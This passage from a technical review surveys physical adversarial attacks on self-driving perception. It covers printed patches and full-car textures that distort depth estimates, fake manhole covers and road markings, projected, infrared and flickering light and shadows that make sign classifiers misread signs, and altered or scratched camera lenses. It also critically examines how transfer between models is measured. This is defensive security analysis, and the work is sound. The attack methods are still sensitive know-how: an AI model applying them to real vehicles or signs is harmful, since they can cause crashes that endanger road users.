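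Guesmi and colleagues' patch affected 99% of the region around near objects in tests against Monodepth2 on KITTI images. They scaled inverse depth from 0 at the farthest point in an image to 1 at the nearest, and counted any change above 0.1 as an effect on near objects. This threshold is much lower than the 10 metres in Cheng and colleagues' affected ratio.

The average change for these objects was 0.55. The paper treats this as a 55% increase in distance, so that a car 20 metres away seems to be 31 metres away. This conversion is wrong because the scale measures inverse depth. If 0 meant infinite distance, a fall from 0.8 to 0.25 would more than triple the estimated distance. The abstract gives an error of more than 14 metres, but the tables do not report errors in metres. *APARATE* reports no test with a printed patch.

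*Physical Adversarial Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation via Shape-Varying Patches* puts even more emphasis on the part of the car outside the patch. Its loss uses $x^2$ under the patch and $e^x$ for the rest of the car, where $x$ is the difference from the target depth. Since $e^x$ rises faster than $x^2$ for positive $x$, changing the depth estimates for the uncovered pixels reduces the loss most.

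A patch covering 11% of the car caused a depth error of 19.18 metres on Monodepth2 when optimised with the full loss. The error was 17.72 metres with only the loss term for the uncovered pixels, and 7.34 metres with only the term for the patch. The patch's shape mattered little for making the car seem farther away. Rectangles and other quadrilaterals both caused errors of 19.18 metres, and circles 19.27. When the goal was to give the car the same depth as its background, circles and quadrilaterals caused errors of about 11.7 metres, and rectangles 9.5.

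The team also put printed patches on a real car 7 metres from the camera, in scenes with one or several cars, and reported depth errors above 7 metres. The paper shows example images from this test but gives no success rate over many frames or distances. It acknowledges that strong light can wash out the pattern and that rain, snow or poor visibility also weaken the attack.

In *SAAM*, Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023) tried to make a patch that looked like a painting or poster. They started from a natural picture and limited how much the optimisation could change each pixel. Their images came from NYUv2, a dataset of indoor scenes. A patch covering 0.7% of the image caused a reported depth error of 57% on the network DiverseDepth and 53% on Monodepth2. The error was somewhat lower on two newer networks, GLPDepth (43%) and MIMDepth (41%).

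*SAAM* averages its errors only over the pixels under the patch, so its affected ratio of nearly 100% means that the patch appeared at the wrong depth, not that a whole object did. The paper says anyone could easily print and use the patch, but it reports no test of a printed patch. Its images are also of indoor scenes, so it is weak evidence about roads.

Error figures from different studies are hard to compare even for the same attack. Cheng and colleagues measured an error of 16.84 metres for their own patch on Monodepth2. The shape-varying patch study ran Cheng's published code in its own scenes and measured 7.19 metres. The same study measured 16.68 metres for *APARATE*, which supports that attack's strength in digital images despite the faulty conversion.

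### A texture over the whole vehicle

A patch on a car's rear is of little use against a camera that sees the car from the side. In *Physical 3D Adversarial Attacks against Monocular Depth Estimation in Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2024) therefore covered the entire vehicle with a repeated pattern, an attack they call 3D2Fool.

The software takes a 128 × 128 pixel square, flips or rotates it at random, and repeats it six times in each direction. It then cuts a random 512 × 512 pixel section from the resulting sheet and wraps it around a 3D model of a car. Because the section changes at each step, the pattern cannot depend on which part covers a door or a headlight. The same square can therefore cover a different vehicle, and an attacker does not have to align the print exactly.

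A renderer then produces an image of the car from a chosen viewpoint, in a way that lets the software calculate how each pixel of the square affects the depth estimate. The software adds shadows, glare, rain and fog, and pastes the car into scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator. The loss again pushes inverse depth towards zero over the whole car, with penalties for rough patterns and unprintable colours. Repeating the square increased the depth error more than the weather effects did. With neither, the error on Monodepth2 was 7.67 metres. Repetition alone raised it to 11.06 metres, the weather effects alone to 8.15, and both together to 12.75.

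For comparison, Zheng and colleagues recomputed four earlier attacks on their own images and spread those patterns over the whole car as well. The table shows mean depth errors in metres, measured in CARLA with cameras 3 to 15 metres away. Robustdepth is a network trained partly on simulated bad weather.

| Surface of the car | Monodepth2 | DepthHints | ManyDepth | Robustdepth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
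| Ordinary paint | 1.25 | 1.12 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Random colours | 3.07 | 2.83 | 1.09 | 0.24 |
| Pattern by Yamanaka and colleagues | 6.14 | 5.79 | 2.62 | 0.83 |
| Pattern by Cheng and colleagues | 5.62 | 4.78 | 2.20 | 0.51 |
| *APARATE* | 6.88 | 6.05 | 3.13 | 0.95 |
| *SAAM* | 2.82 | 2.21 | 1.01 | 0.31 |
| 3D2Fool | 12.75 | 10.31 | 6.78 | 2.24 |

The comparison favours 3D2Fool, because the earlier patterns were designed as flat patches and lose some of their effect when the software bends them around a car. Random, unoptimised colours raised the error on Monodepth2 from 1.25 to 3.07 metres, more than the *SAAM* pattern did. An unusual surface can evidently disturb a depth network without any attack, so a road test needs a control with an ordinary pattern.

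Against Robustdepth, the error was only 2.24 metres, and 3.2% of the car's pixels shifted by 10 metres or more, compared with 49.6% on Monodepth2. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to Robustdepth's weather training, which was not designed as a defence against adversarial patterns. The success of 3D2Fool therefore depends heavily on which network the car uses.

The attack's effect also depends on the viewing direction. On Monodepth2, the error exceeded 20 metres at angles of 60° to 120° and 230° to 300°, which make up just over a third of the circle. If the test images covered all directions evenly, the error in the remaining directions must have averaged less than 9 metres for the overall mean to be 12.75 metres. The two high-error ranges lie roughly opposite each other, so they are probably views of the car's long sides. A car following in the same lane sees the rear, where the attack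 would then be weaker than the overall mean suggests.

Changes in weather had little effect on the attack. Compared with cloudy conditions, the error it caused fell by 3.9% in sunshine and 3.4% in rain, while the error caused by Yamanaka and colleagues' pattern fell by 19.1% and 6.7%. The attack was stronger in fog, but Monodepth2 also made larger errors on ordinary cars there. The attack used the same pattern on other objects, causing errors of 14.11 metres on a truck, 15.07 metres on a bus and 8.37 metres on a pedestrian.

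For the physical test, the team printed the texture and pasted it onto a 1:24 scale model of a Tesla Model Y. They took 300 photographs with a phone, indoors and outdoors, from different directions and distances. Monodepth2's mean error was 10.21 metres outdoors and 10.67 metres indoors, compared with 1.05 and 1.22 metres for the scale model's normal surface.

An error of 10 metres on a toy car is possible because a 1:24 car half a metre away looks as large in the image as a full-size car 12 metres away, and the network was trained on full-size cars. The test shows that the texture still works after being printed and photographed on a curved surface, though a scale model leaves out much of what happens on a road. Zheng and colleagues left black-box attacks to future work.

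An attacker using 3D2Fool would have to wrap a whole vehicle in a repeating pattern of up to ten colours. The vehicle's owner could do this, since commercial vehicles often carry full-body advertising, but it would take far more material than Cheng's patch and be much more conspicuous.

### Patterns on the road

An attacker can also change the road instead of the vehicle. In *Adversarial Manhole*, Suryanto, Adiputra and colleagues (2024) designed a patch that resembles a manhole cover and makes flat road look like a nearby obstacle, so that the car brakes or swerves for no reason. The depth loss, the negative logarithm of inverse depth over the patch, falls as the road appears closer. The patch also attacks semantic segmentation, which assigns each pixel a type such as "road" or "person".

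A patch on the road appears strongly foreshortened. The usual random changes of angle and size reproduce this poorly, so Suryanto and colleagues used the simulator's depth data to calculate where each point of the cover would lie on the road surface. When they replaced this step with ordinary random perspective changes, the depth error fell from 42% to 25% of the correct distance.

In still images from CARLA, the cover changed Monodepth2's estimates in the patch area by 43% on average. The error spread over an area more than twice the size of the patch. Ordinary manhole covers and random patterns changed the estimates by only 3% to 4%, so the computed pattern caused nearly all the effect. New covers computed for DepthHints and ManyDepth, with the same segmentation network, caused errors of 33% and 28%.

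Suryanto and colleagues also simulated a car approaching the cover, which began to affect the depth estimate when the camera was 2.4 metres away. At 50 km/h, a car travels that distance in 0.17 seconds and needs about 16 metres to brake to a stop. It would pass over the cover before it could respond usefully, though it might still brake afterwards. The simulated camera was also only 1 metre above the road and had a clear view of the ground just ahead. In many cars, the bonnet hides that part of the road from a camera behind the windscreen. The attack may matter more for slow delivery robots or cars that are parking. *Adversarial Manhole* calls the approach a physical simulation but reports no test with a printed cover.

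*Beware of Road Markings*, a 2024 paper from the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, also moves the pattern onto the road, but disguises it as a road marking. *pi-Jack*, from the 2024 USENIX Security conference, alters perspective cues in the scene. Both approaches are consistent with van Dijk and de Croon's finding that MonoDepth estimated a car's distance largely from where the car touched the ground. If a network relies on an object's surroundings, an attacker may be able to change the object's estimated distance without altering the object, in which case a driver who inspected the vehicle ahead would find nothing wrong with it.

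### Whether a second camera helps

Two cameras can triangulate distance instead of inferring it from appearance. Zhao, Huai and colleagues (2025) write in *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* that this defeats most attacks designed for a single camera. However, they also computed a full-car texture designed for both views, which caused large errors in five two-camera networks in simulation and hid a 1:30 scale model in photographs taken with a pair of phones.

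## Attacks with projected light, lasers, shadows and altered lenses

A printed pattern stays in place until someone removes it, and anyone who walks past can inspect it. An attacker who manipulates light can switch the effect off after a few seconds, and people cannot see infrared light or very fast flicker. But the light has to stand out against its surroundings, hit the right surface and, in some attacks, be synchronized with the victim's camera. Attackers who alter the camera's lens avoid these difficulties but need access to the victim's car.

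### Projecting a pattern onto a sign

In *SLAP* ("short-lived adversarial perturbations"), Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2020) used an office projector to hide a stop sign from neural networks. A projector can only add light to a surface, so most patterns on a stop sign come out reddish. To find out which colours were possible, the team projected 27 colours onto the sign, filmed the results, and trained a small network to predict what the camera would record. This network replaced the non-printability score in the usual optimisation over random sizes, angles and brightness levels.

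The attack weakens as ambient light increases. The projector delivered about 800 lux of illumination to the sign. With 120 lux of ambient light, an area fully lit by the projector receives nearly eight times as much light as an unlit one. The ratio falls to 2.3 with 600 lux of ambient light and to 1.04 on a sunny day with 18,000 lux, which leaves almost no pattern.

The team filmed the sign indoors from up to 12 metres away and up to 30° to either side. The table shows the share of frames in which each network missed the sign when the projection was computed for that network.

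| Target network | 120 lux | 300 lux | 600 lux |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO v3 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 17.8% |
| Mask R-CNN | 97.1% | 14.0% | 0.4% |
| GTSRB-CNN | 99.9% | 48.0% | 7.2% |
| LISA-CNN | 100.0% | 100.0% | 57.5% |

Mask R-CNN, an extension of Faster R-CNN, was the hardest to fool. It sometimes recognised a stop sign from its octagonal outline alone, which a projection onto the sign's face does not change.

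In the road test, a car drove towards the sign at 10 to 15 km/h shortly before sunset, in about 120 lux of ambient light. Between 18 and 7 metres from the sign, the attack worked in every frame against the two classifiers and in over 77% of frames against the two detectors. The team reused projections computed indoors, so an attacker could prepare patterns for different light levels in advance. Lovisotto and colleagues consider the attack feasible below about 400 lux, such as around sunset or under dark clouds, but at 300 lux it mostly failed to fool Mask R-CNN.

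### Casting a shadow

Sunlight washes out a projection but makes a shadow attack possible. In *Shadows can be Dangerous*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022) darkened a triangle on the sign. In 400 photographs, they found that shadows reduced lightness to 43% of its normal value on average but hardly changed colour. They could therefore simulate a shadow by multiplying the lightness of each pixel in the triangle by $k$ ≈ 0.43.

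The attacker chooses only the positions of the triangle's three corners. The search uses the classifier's confidence scores and does not need its weights. It took an average of 91 queries for LISA-CNN and 127 for GTSRB-CNN, and produced a wrong label for 98.2% and 90.5% of the digital test images. With a faint shadow ($k = 0.7$), the rates fell to 73% and 67%.

Outdoors, the team used a piece of cardboard to cast a shadow on a 25 mph sign and filmed one approach of 220 frames. The classifier misclassified the sign in every frame, labeling it 35 mph in 95.9% of them. This is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a car, because it comes from one video of one sign, and the team drew the box around the sign by hand in each frame. The attacker also cannot directly choose which wrong label the classifier gives, because a triangular shadow can change the image in too few ways.

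Because the sun moves, a fixed piece of cardboard produces the harmful shadow only at a certain time of day. Zhong and colleagues simulated this for eight German speed-limit signs, with the attack set for 8:30 a.m. The misreadings lasted from dozens of seconds to several minutes. In one case, the classifier read a 30 km/h sign as 80 km/h for about two minutes. An attacker could target rush hour without returning each day if the sky stayed clear and nobody removed the cardboard. At night, the attack needs a strong lamp.

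### Light that people cannot see

Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which people cannot see. Most ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks it, but some car cameras do not. In *Invisible Reflections*, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues (2024) shone an infrared laser at parts of a traffic sign, which made bright patches appear on the sign in images from cameras without the filter. The team reported a 100% success rate against stop and speed-limit signs. An earlier infrared attack required the attacker to keep a laser aimed at the camera of a moving car, but this one only requires aiming at a stationary sign.

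*Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) reports average success above 90% for almost all tested positions of a stationary camera. Success fell at some positions farther away and to the side, where the light source's reflection on the sign became more prominent. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) replaces the fixed pattern with a rapidly rotating infrared display, which appears to the camera as a complete image. The attacker can change the pattern or switch it on when a particular car approaches, and does not need a high-power laser. All three attacks are weak against cameras with infrared-blocking filters, which record the sign much as a person sees it.

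Visible light can also escape notice if it flickers too fast for the eye, above roughly 50 to 90 times per second. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, used such a lamp in an attack called GhostStripe. Many car cameras expose an image row by row, from top to bottom. If the light on a sign changes colour during this process, different rows record different colours and the sign appears striped. For one colour channel, the value of the pixel in column $u$ and row $v$ is

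$$I(u,v) = I_{amb}(u,v) + I_{att}(u,v)\,g(v), \qquad g(v) = \frac{1}{t_{exp}}\int_{v\,t_{ro}}^{v\,t_{ro}+t_{exp}} f(t)\,dt$$

where $I_{amb}$ is the image under ambient light, $I_{att}$ is what the lamp adds at full power, and $f(t)$ is the lamp's brightness over time, between 0 and 1. Each row is exposed for a time $t_{exp}$ and starts $t_{ro}$ after the row above it. The factor $g(v)$ is therefore the lamp's average brightness while row $v$ is exposed.

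Suppose the rows start 15 microseconds apart and the sign is 100 rows tall in the image. The camera then scans the sign in 1.5 milliseconds, so a lamp that changes colour every 0.5 milliseconds leaves three bands. If each row's exposure lasts much longer than 0.5 milliseconds, the row mixes several colours and the bands fade. Strong ambient light also weakens the bands, because $I_{amb}$ then dominates the sum.

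Striping a single frame achieves little if the stripes drift across the sign and the label changes from frame to frame. The basic version of GhostStripe keeps the stripes steady by tracking the approaching car from the roadside and matching the lamp's cycle to the camera's frame rate, but the attacker cannot control where on the sign the stripes appear or which wrong label results. A more precise version lets the attacker choose the label by using a sensor on the camera's power wire to detect when each frame begins, but this requires access to the victim's car.

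The two versions achieved success rates of up to 94% and 97% on an outdoor testbed. The camera was a model from the reference design for Baidu's Apollo platform, which makes the test more realistic than one with a phone. But the stripes fooled the classifier while having a negligible effect on the detector that located the sign. Guo and colleagues also assume that the attacker can at least run the victim's classifier, which is difficult with closed commercial software.

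Retroreflective patches send light back towards its source, so they can be inconspicuous by day and shine brightly towards an approaching car at night. The victim's headlights supply the light, so the attacker needs no lamp or precise timing. *WIP: Adversarial Retroreflective Patches* (2024), a work-in-progress paper, describes the attack as particularly effective in the dark, when a printed pattern is harder for a camera to see. The attacker needs physical access to the sign once, as with an ordinary sticker. The driver may also notice the bright patch, because they sit close to the headlights.

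### Projecting onto an object to change its depth

Projected light can also make an object vanish from a depth map. In *Projection-based Adversarial Attack using Physics-in-the-Loop Optimization for Monocular Depth Estimation*, Kusakabe, Hirose and colleagues (2025) used software that projects candidate patterns onto the real object, photographs each one, and runs the depth network on the photographs. It then generates new candidates that resemble the best ones. This avoids having to simulate the projector, surface and camera. The method needs the network's depth maps but not its weights.

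The team tested it on a 1:12 scale model of an indoor scene, aiming to give furniture the same depth as the background. A pattern optimised in simulation made half of a locker disappear in the simulated scene, but had a much weaker effect when projected onto the scale model. Optimising the pattern with the real camera produced an effect comparable to the simulated one. The method also worked on the small version of Depth Anything V2. The locker scored 0.312 on a scale from 0 (merged with the background) to 1 (fully present).

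This search would be hard to carry out on a street. For Depth Anything V2, it ran for 1,700 rounds of 32 patterns, or about 54,000 projections. Even at 30 patterns per second, that would take half an hour, and the scene would have to stay unchanged throughout. Kusakabe and colleagues acknowledge that the finished pattern is plainly visible.

### Placing a lens in front of the camera

A projection onto a sign or van changes the light that reaches every passing camera, although it may not fool every network. Infrared light affects only cameras without an infrared filter, and GhostStripe times its flickering light to one camera at a time. An altered lens covers a single camera, so it affects only that car, wherever it drives.

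Zhou, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving*, placed an additional lens a few centimetres in front of the camera. A concave lens shrinks the image, so objects seem farther away, and a convex lens can enlarge it, so they seem nearer. If the lens scales the image by a factor $m$ and the software still assumes the original focal length, the estimated distance becomes

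$$Z' = \frac{Z}{m}$$

With $m = 0.9$, a car 10 metres away seems 11.1 metres away. The team attributes the effect to the object's apparent size. Van Dijk and de Croon found that size alone did not change MonoDepth's estimates. However, a centred lens also moves the point where the car touches the road towards the middle of the image, so apparent size and vertical position indicate the same wrong distance.

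The team tested the lenses on an iPhone and on the camera of a prototype autonomous vehicle, with objects 6, 9 and 12 metres away. On average, the estimated distance differed from the one the attacker had calculated by 11.5% with concave lenses and 29.8% with convex ones. A lower percentage means the attacker controls the error more precisely. An earlier version of the work, *Optical Lens Attack on Deep Learning Based Monocular Depth Estimation* (2024), counts deviations below 15% as accurate. By that standard, the attacker can control how much farther away a car seems, which is the more dangerous error, but not how much closer. He and colleagues put the shift in the physical tests at 2.7 metres.

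Stronger distortion also brings more blur. Some convex lenses blurred the image so much that YOLO v8 no longer detected the car, and Zhou and colleagues left these cases out of the 29.8% average. Blur could also let the driving system detect the tampering, and they concede that their device is noticeable.

They also simulated a crash in CARLA, in which a car braked too late and hit a fire truck. For this test, they altered the simulator's exact depth map instead of running a depth network on a distorted image. The crash illustrates what a large depth error can do, but does not show that a real lens would cause it.

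### Scratching the lens

A scratch is less conspicuous than an extra lens and has little effect until a bright light hits it and scatters into a long streak across the image. If the light comes from the headlights of the car ahead, or from the sun reflected in its bodywork, the streak follows that car from frame to frame. He et al. used software to choose the angle and position of two scratches so that the streaks would shift the estimated distance in one direction.

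Digital tests on 33 recorded driving scenes compared these scratches with random ones. The table shows the average change in estimated distance at night, as a percentage of the true distance.

| Depth network | Random scratches | Optimised for nearer | Optimised for farther |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | −7.8% | −29.1% | +8.5% |
| md4all | −3.3% | −32.4% | +23.0% |
| DCPI-Depth | +6.2% | −8.8% | +35.9% |

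The optimised scratches clearly had a larger effect than ordinary damage, but no network's output was equally easy to shift in both directions. On scenes and vehicles not used in the optimisation, they kept 24% to 92% of their effect, even though the target vehicles were at similar distances and angles.

For the physical test, the team mounted two cameras one above the other, each behind a transparent cover, and scratched one of the covers. A white SUV then drove towards them. The attack worked best when the SUV was about 15 to 30 metres away. In the strongest case, md4all estimated its distance at about 26 metres with the scratched cover and 20 metres with the clean one. When the SUV approached at night with its lights off, the scratched cover changed md4all's estimates by only 0.1% on average, so the error came from the streaks rather than from the scratches alone.

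The team kept the cameras still on a tripod and did not test scratches on a windscreen. Many cars mount their front camera behind the windscreen, and a scratch there would be farther from the lens, which would change the streak. The attack fails when streaks from many other lights cover the target.

The error also occurred in a separate test with a commercial stereo camera, despite its second lens. With a scratched cover over one lens, the camera measured the distance to a surface as about 2 metres when it was 21 metres.

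## How transfer between models is measured, and what the measurements show

In most tests so far, researchers computed the adversarial pattern on the same network they then attacked. An attacker targeting a car with closed software usually has to compute it on a surrogate network instead. How much of the effect transfers depends on what differs between the computation and the test, which may be the network, the object, the scene or the type of sign, and on how researchers count successes.

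### Five answers from one test

Suppose someone uses network A to compute a sticker pattern, puts the sticker on a stop sign and films the sign for 100 frames. Network B, the target, misses the sign in 45 of those frames, so the raw success rate is 45%.

The sticker may not have caused all of these misses. Suppose B also misses an unaltered stop sign in 20 of the 45 frames, perhaps because the sign is still far away. The attack then caused at most 25 misses in the 80 frames in which B reads the unaltered sign correctly, a success rate of at most 31%.

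A sticker also covers part of the sign, whatever its pattern. If model B misses the sign in 30 frames when the sticker shows random colours, the computed pattern adds only 15 percentage points.

To find out what the attacker loses by not having B's weights, the researcher can compute another pattern on B itself. If that pattern hides the sign in 90 frames, the transferred one is half as effective. Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, use a stricter ratio that first subtracts the network's performance without any attack. Applied to transfer, it is

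$$\eta = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{transfer}} - P_{\text{clean}}}{P_{\text{white-box}} - P_{\text{clean}}}$$

where $P$ is the share of frames that B reads correctly. In the example, these shares are 55%, 80% and 10%, so $\eta$ is 36.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw success on the target | 45% |
| Success where the target reads the clean sign | 31% |
| Success relative to a white-box pattern | 50% |
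| The same ratio after subtracting clean errors | 36% |
| Gain over a random sticker | 15 percentage points |

The success rate over frames that the model reads correctly without the sticker is the closest measure of the harm the sticker does. Only a comparison with a random sticker shows whether the computed pattern itself transferred.

Researchers can also raise the transfer rate by choosing which patterns to test. The digital transfer test in *The Outline of Deception* used only altered signs that had already fooled the source network, and up to 74% of them also fooled another network. If an attack fools its source network on 80% of signs and 74% of those successes transfer, it fools both networks on 59% of all signs.

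### Between depth networks

Cheng and colleagues used each of three depth networks to compute a patch for the rear of a black SUV, then tested every patch on all three networks. The table shows the mean depth error in metres.

| Patch computed on | Error on Monodepth2 | Error on DepthHints | Error on ManyDepth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 | 12.84 | 1.90 | 0.304 |
| DepthHints | 9.037 | 10.027 | 0.524 |
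| ManyDepth | 4.649 | 1.926 | 5.876 |

The Monodepth2 patch keeps 15% of its effect on DepthHints and 2% on ManyDepth. The DepthHints patch keeps 90% of its effect on Monodepth2, and the ManyDepth patch keeps 79%. The error is nearly five times as large when a patch moves from DepthHints to Monodepth2 as when one moves the other way, and fifteen times as large from ManyDepth to Monodepth2 as in the reverse direction.

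The transfer rate here also depends on the denominator. The ManyDepth patch causes 4.649 metres of error on Monodepth2, which is 79% of the error it causes on ManyDepth, so most of its effect transfers. But that is only 36% of the error Monodepth2's own patch causes, and the gap shows how much an attacker would gain from having the target's weights.

Of the three networks, Monodepth2 is the easiest to fool with a patch optimized on another network, and it is also the most common target in this research. A successful transfer to Monodepth2 is therefore weak evidence that a patch would work on other networks. Monodepth2 also had the largest white-box error, but its patch transferred worst, so an attacker who did not know the target would have done badly by choosing the surrogate with the largest white-box error. One patch per network is too few to establish this as a general rule.

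The three networks are also similar to one another. All three were trained with self-supervision on KITTI videos and stereo pairs, and the same laboratory published their code. A network that a carmaker trained on its own recordings probably differs more from Monodepth2 than DepthHints does.

The comparison doesn't include a random patch as a control. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, random colours over a whole car raised the error on DepthHints by 1.7 metres. This suggests that an error of 1.9 metres could be a reaction to any unfamiliar surface, although the random colours covered far more of the car than Cheng's patch. The 9-metre error on Monodepth2 is much harder to explain that way.

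Earlier digital tests found even less transfer. *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction* (2020) made invisible changes to whole images so that the scene would seem nearer or farther away. The changes did not transfer in either direction between PackNet, which has a different architecture, and Monodepth or Monodepth2. Between Monodepth and Monodepth2, transfer got worse as the permitted change grew. The paper suggests that the larger changes fitted one network too closely.

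A transferred attack can also shift the depth estimate in the wrong direction. He et al. report that the effect of their lens scratches carried over to other depth networks but weakened on 3D object detectors. They claim a consistent direction of error only for the network on which they optimised a scratch. Because mean depth error ignores direction, an evaluation that uses it would still count a shift in the wrong direction as a success.

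For networks that use two cameras, *DepthVanish* (2025) shows example depth maps in which a patch transfers between several models, though less reliably on KITTI than on another driving dataset.

### Between objects, scenes and datasets

Moving a patch to another vehicle weakens the attack much less than moving it to another network. Cheng and colleagues computed patches for the black SUV, a blue sedan and a grey truck, all on Monodepth2, and digitally pasted each patch onto all three vehicles. The errors are again in metres.

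| Patch computed for | Error on SUV | Error on sedan | Error on truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUV | 12.84 | 7.89 | 9.66 |
| Sedan | 9.11 | 10.23 | 5.37 |
| Truck | 6.36 | 8.72 | 11.58 |

The patches keep between 52% and 89% of their effect on a vehicle other than the one they were designed for. The smallest depth error in these cases, 5.37 metres, is larger than five of the six errors that patches caused on a network they were not designed for. An attacker who knows the network can therefore be fairly effective without knowing exactly which vehicle will carry the patch.

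Results from He and colleagues show that the share of an attack's effect that remains on unseen scenes can mislead. At night, a scratch meant to make the network DCPI-Depth underestimate the distance to cars kept 92% of its effect, the best ratio in the test, but the original shift was only about 7% of the true distance, leaving 6% on unseen scenes. A scratch meant to make md4all overestimate the distance kept 90% of a 31% shift, leaving 28%.

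Patterns can also transfer between datasets. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, optimised a patch on INRIA, a collection of images of people, and tested it on two general image collections, MS-COCO and Pascal VOC. On MS-COCO, the patch lowered YOLO v5's mean average precision, a detection score from 0 to 100, to 23.6, while a plain white patch lowered it only to 53.8. On Pascal VOC, the scores were 19.2 and 40.5 respectively. YOLO v5 was one of the networks the team used to optimise the patch, so these results do not show transfer between networks.

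### Between sign detectors

The most useful comparison for traffic signs comes from Wang and colleagues, who rebuilt three hiding attacks and tested all of them on the same detectors. None of the original teams had published its code, so Wang and colleagues followed the papers and consulted the teams. The rebuilt attacks were not generally weaker than the originals. At the original test distances, they hid the sign from the network they were computed on in 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of cases, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the original papers.

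The transfer test used printed, altered stop signs filmed outdoors from up to 30 metres away. Six detectors processed the frames: YOLO v8, YOLOS, DETR, Mask R-CNN and two versions of Faster R-CNN. The table compares the average frame-level success with the transfer rates in the original papers and with white-box success over the same 30 metres.

| Attack | Transfer in the original paper | Transfer to six detectors | White-box success | Transfer relative to white-box |
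|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues | 18.9% | 42.6% | 56.8% | 75% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 46.1% | 38.9% | 87.1% | 45% |
| Jia and colleagues | 89.8% | 35.7% | 47.5% | 75% |

The original rates differ by a factor of almost five, but the remeasured rates differ by less than seven percentage points. The ranking is also reversed, with the attack that had the worst reported transfer now slightly ahead. Most of the apparent difference between the three methods must therefore have come from test conditions such as the target network, distance and sign. Jia and colleagues used Chinese speed-limit signs, for example, so the fall in their attack's rate from 89.8% to 35.7% may partly reflect the change to stop signs.

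The results by distance raise doubts about what the remeasured rates measure. At 15 to 20 metres, the pattern of Jia and colleagues hid the stop sign from its own network, YOLO v5, in 3.1% of frames, but from the six other detectors in an average of 34.0%. The pattern of Eykholt and colleagues shows a similar gap at 5 to 10 metres, with 10.0% on its own network and 32.0% on the others. If a pattern fails on the network it was made for, its success on other networks is very unlikely to come from features of that network.

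More likely, some of the six detectors miss many partly covered stop signs, or miss even unaltered ones at certain distances. The comparison includes neither an unaltered sign nor one with a random sticker, so it cannot show how much of the roughly 40% comes from the computed patterns. It also averages over frames, so it is weak evidence of how the attack would affect a car that keeps a sign in memory after one clear detection.

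*The Outline of Deception* provides one of these controls for its printed signs. GTSRB-CNN, MobileNetV3, ResNet18 and ResNet50 all read every unaltered print correctly under the same conditions as the altered ones, so ordinary misreadings do not inflate the attack success rates. The edge patterns fooled GTSRB-CNN, the classifier they were designed against, in 78.3% of cases. They also fooled MobileNetV3 in 43.3%, ResNet18 in 46.7% and ResNet50 in 51.7%, which is 55% to 66% of the white-box rate.

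However, the team printed the examples that had transferred best in the digital test, which favours the attack, and did not print a ring of random colours for comparison. Transfer was also asymmetric in this study. In the digital test, patterns computed on GTSRB-CNN often fooled the other three classifiers, but patterns computed on those three rarely fooled GTSRB-CNN.

There is little evidence on transfer between sign types. Etim and Szefer tested their universal sticker only on the three signs they had used to decide where to place it. Wang and colleagues computed separate patterns for stop and 25 mph signs. In their tests on commercial cars, the only patterns that worked were for stop signs.

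### Why patterns transfer, and why they often do not

Networks trained for the same task on similar images tend to learn similar cues. Many depth networks probably rely on edges and on an object's vertical position in the image, and sign detectors probably rely on the red octagon of a stop sign. A pattern that disrupts such a cue should affect every network that depends on it. Many networks also share a backbone, the large first part that turns an image into features, because developers often take it from a public model and add only the final layers themselves.

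The optimisation exploits an accidental property of one network's weights as readily as a cue that all networks share, because either one lowers the loss. Exploiting the accidental property has no effect on another network. The attack overfits to one network, much as a model can learn its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones.

In *Cross-Model Transferability of Adversarial Patches in Real-time Segmentation for Autonomous Driving*, Shekhar, Devkota and colleagues (2025) attacked seven semantic segmentation networks, which label every pixel. They computed a patch on each network, pasted it into the centre of street images and measured how well the predicted areas overlapped with the true ones, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also tested a patch of random noise.

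| Network | Random patch | Patch computed on this network | Strongest patch computed on another network |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIDNet-L | 0.900 | 0.791 | 0.898 |
| PIDNet-M | 0.862 | 0.732 | 0.861 |
| PIDNet-S | 0.865 | 0.779 | 0.863 |
| ICNet | 0.656 | 0.620 | 0.654 |
| BiSeNetV1 | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.712 |
| BiSeNetV2 | 0.684 | 0.299 | 0.684 |
| SegFormer | 0.812 | 0.449 | 0.810 |

Compared with a random-noise patch, no patch optimised for another network lowered any score by more than 0.0023, while the weakest white-box patch lowered its target's score by 0.035. The random patch provides the baseline needed to tell whether the transferred patches did a little damage or none. The patches still worked against their own target networks on street images not used to optimise them, so they had overfitted to the network but not to the scenes.

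PIDNet-L, PIDNet-M and PIDNet-S are three sizes of the same design, and all seven networks were trained on the same street images, so shared data and a shared design are not enough for transfer. The optimisation may have contributed to this result, because Shekhar and colleagues changed the size and orientation of the street images but always pasted the patch in afterwards at the same size. Without blurring or rescaling, the patch could rely on fine details that suit a single network. The test was also purely digital, and transfer in segmentation may differ from transfer in sign recognition and depth estimation.

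### Computing a pattern on several networks

If a pattern overfits to one network, the obvious remedy is to compute it on several. An ensemble attack minimises the weighted sum of the losses on $M$ surrogates:

$$\min_p \sum_{m=1}^{M} \alpha_m\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[L_m(t(p))\big]$$

Here $L_m$ is the attack loss on surrogate $m$, $\alpha_m$ is its weight, and $t$ is a random change of view, as in EOT. The method treats the choice of network as one more source of variation, like distance or lighting. Exploiting a weakness that only one surrogate has lowers only that surrogate's term in the sum.

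In *Targeted Adversarial Perturbations for Monocular Depth Prediction*, a perturbation optimised for Monodepth and Monodepth2 together fooled each network as well as one optimised for that network alone. Adding two separately computed perturbations also affected both networks, though less so as the permitted perturbation size grew. One perturbation can therefore work against two known networks, but these are white-box results for both. Measuring transfer requires testing such a perturbation on a network that was not used to compute it.

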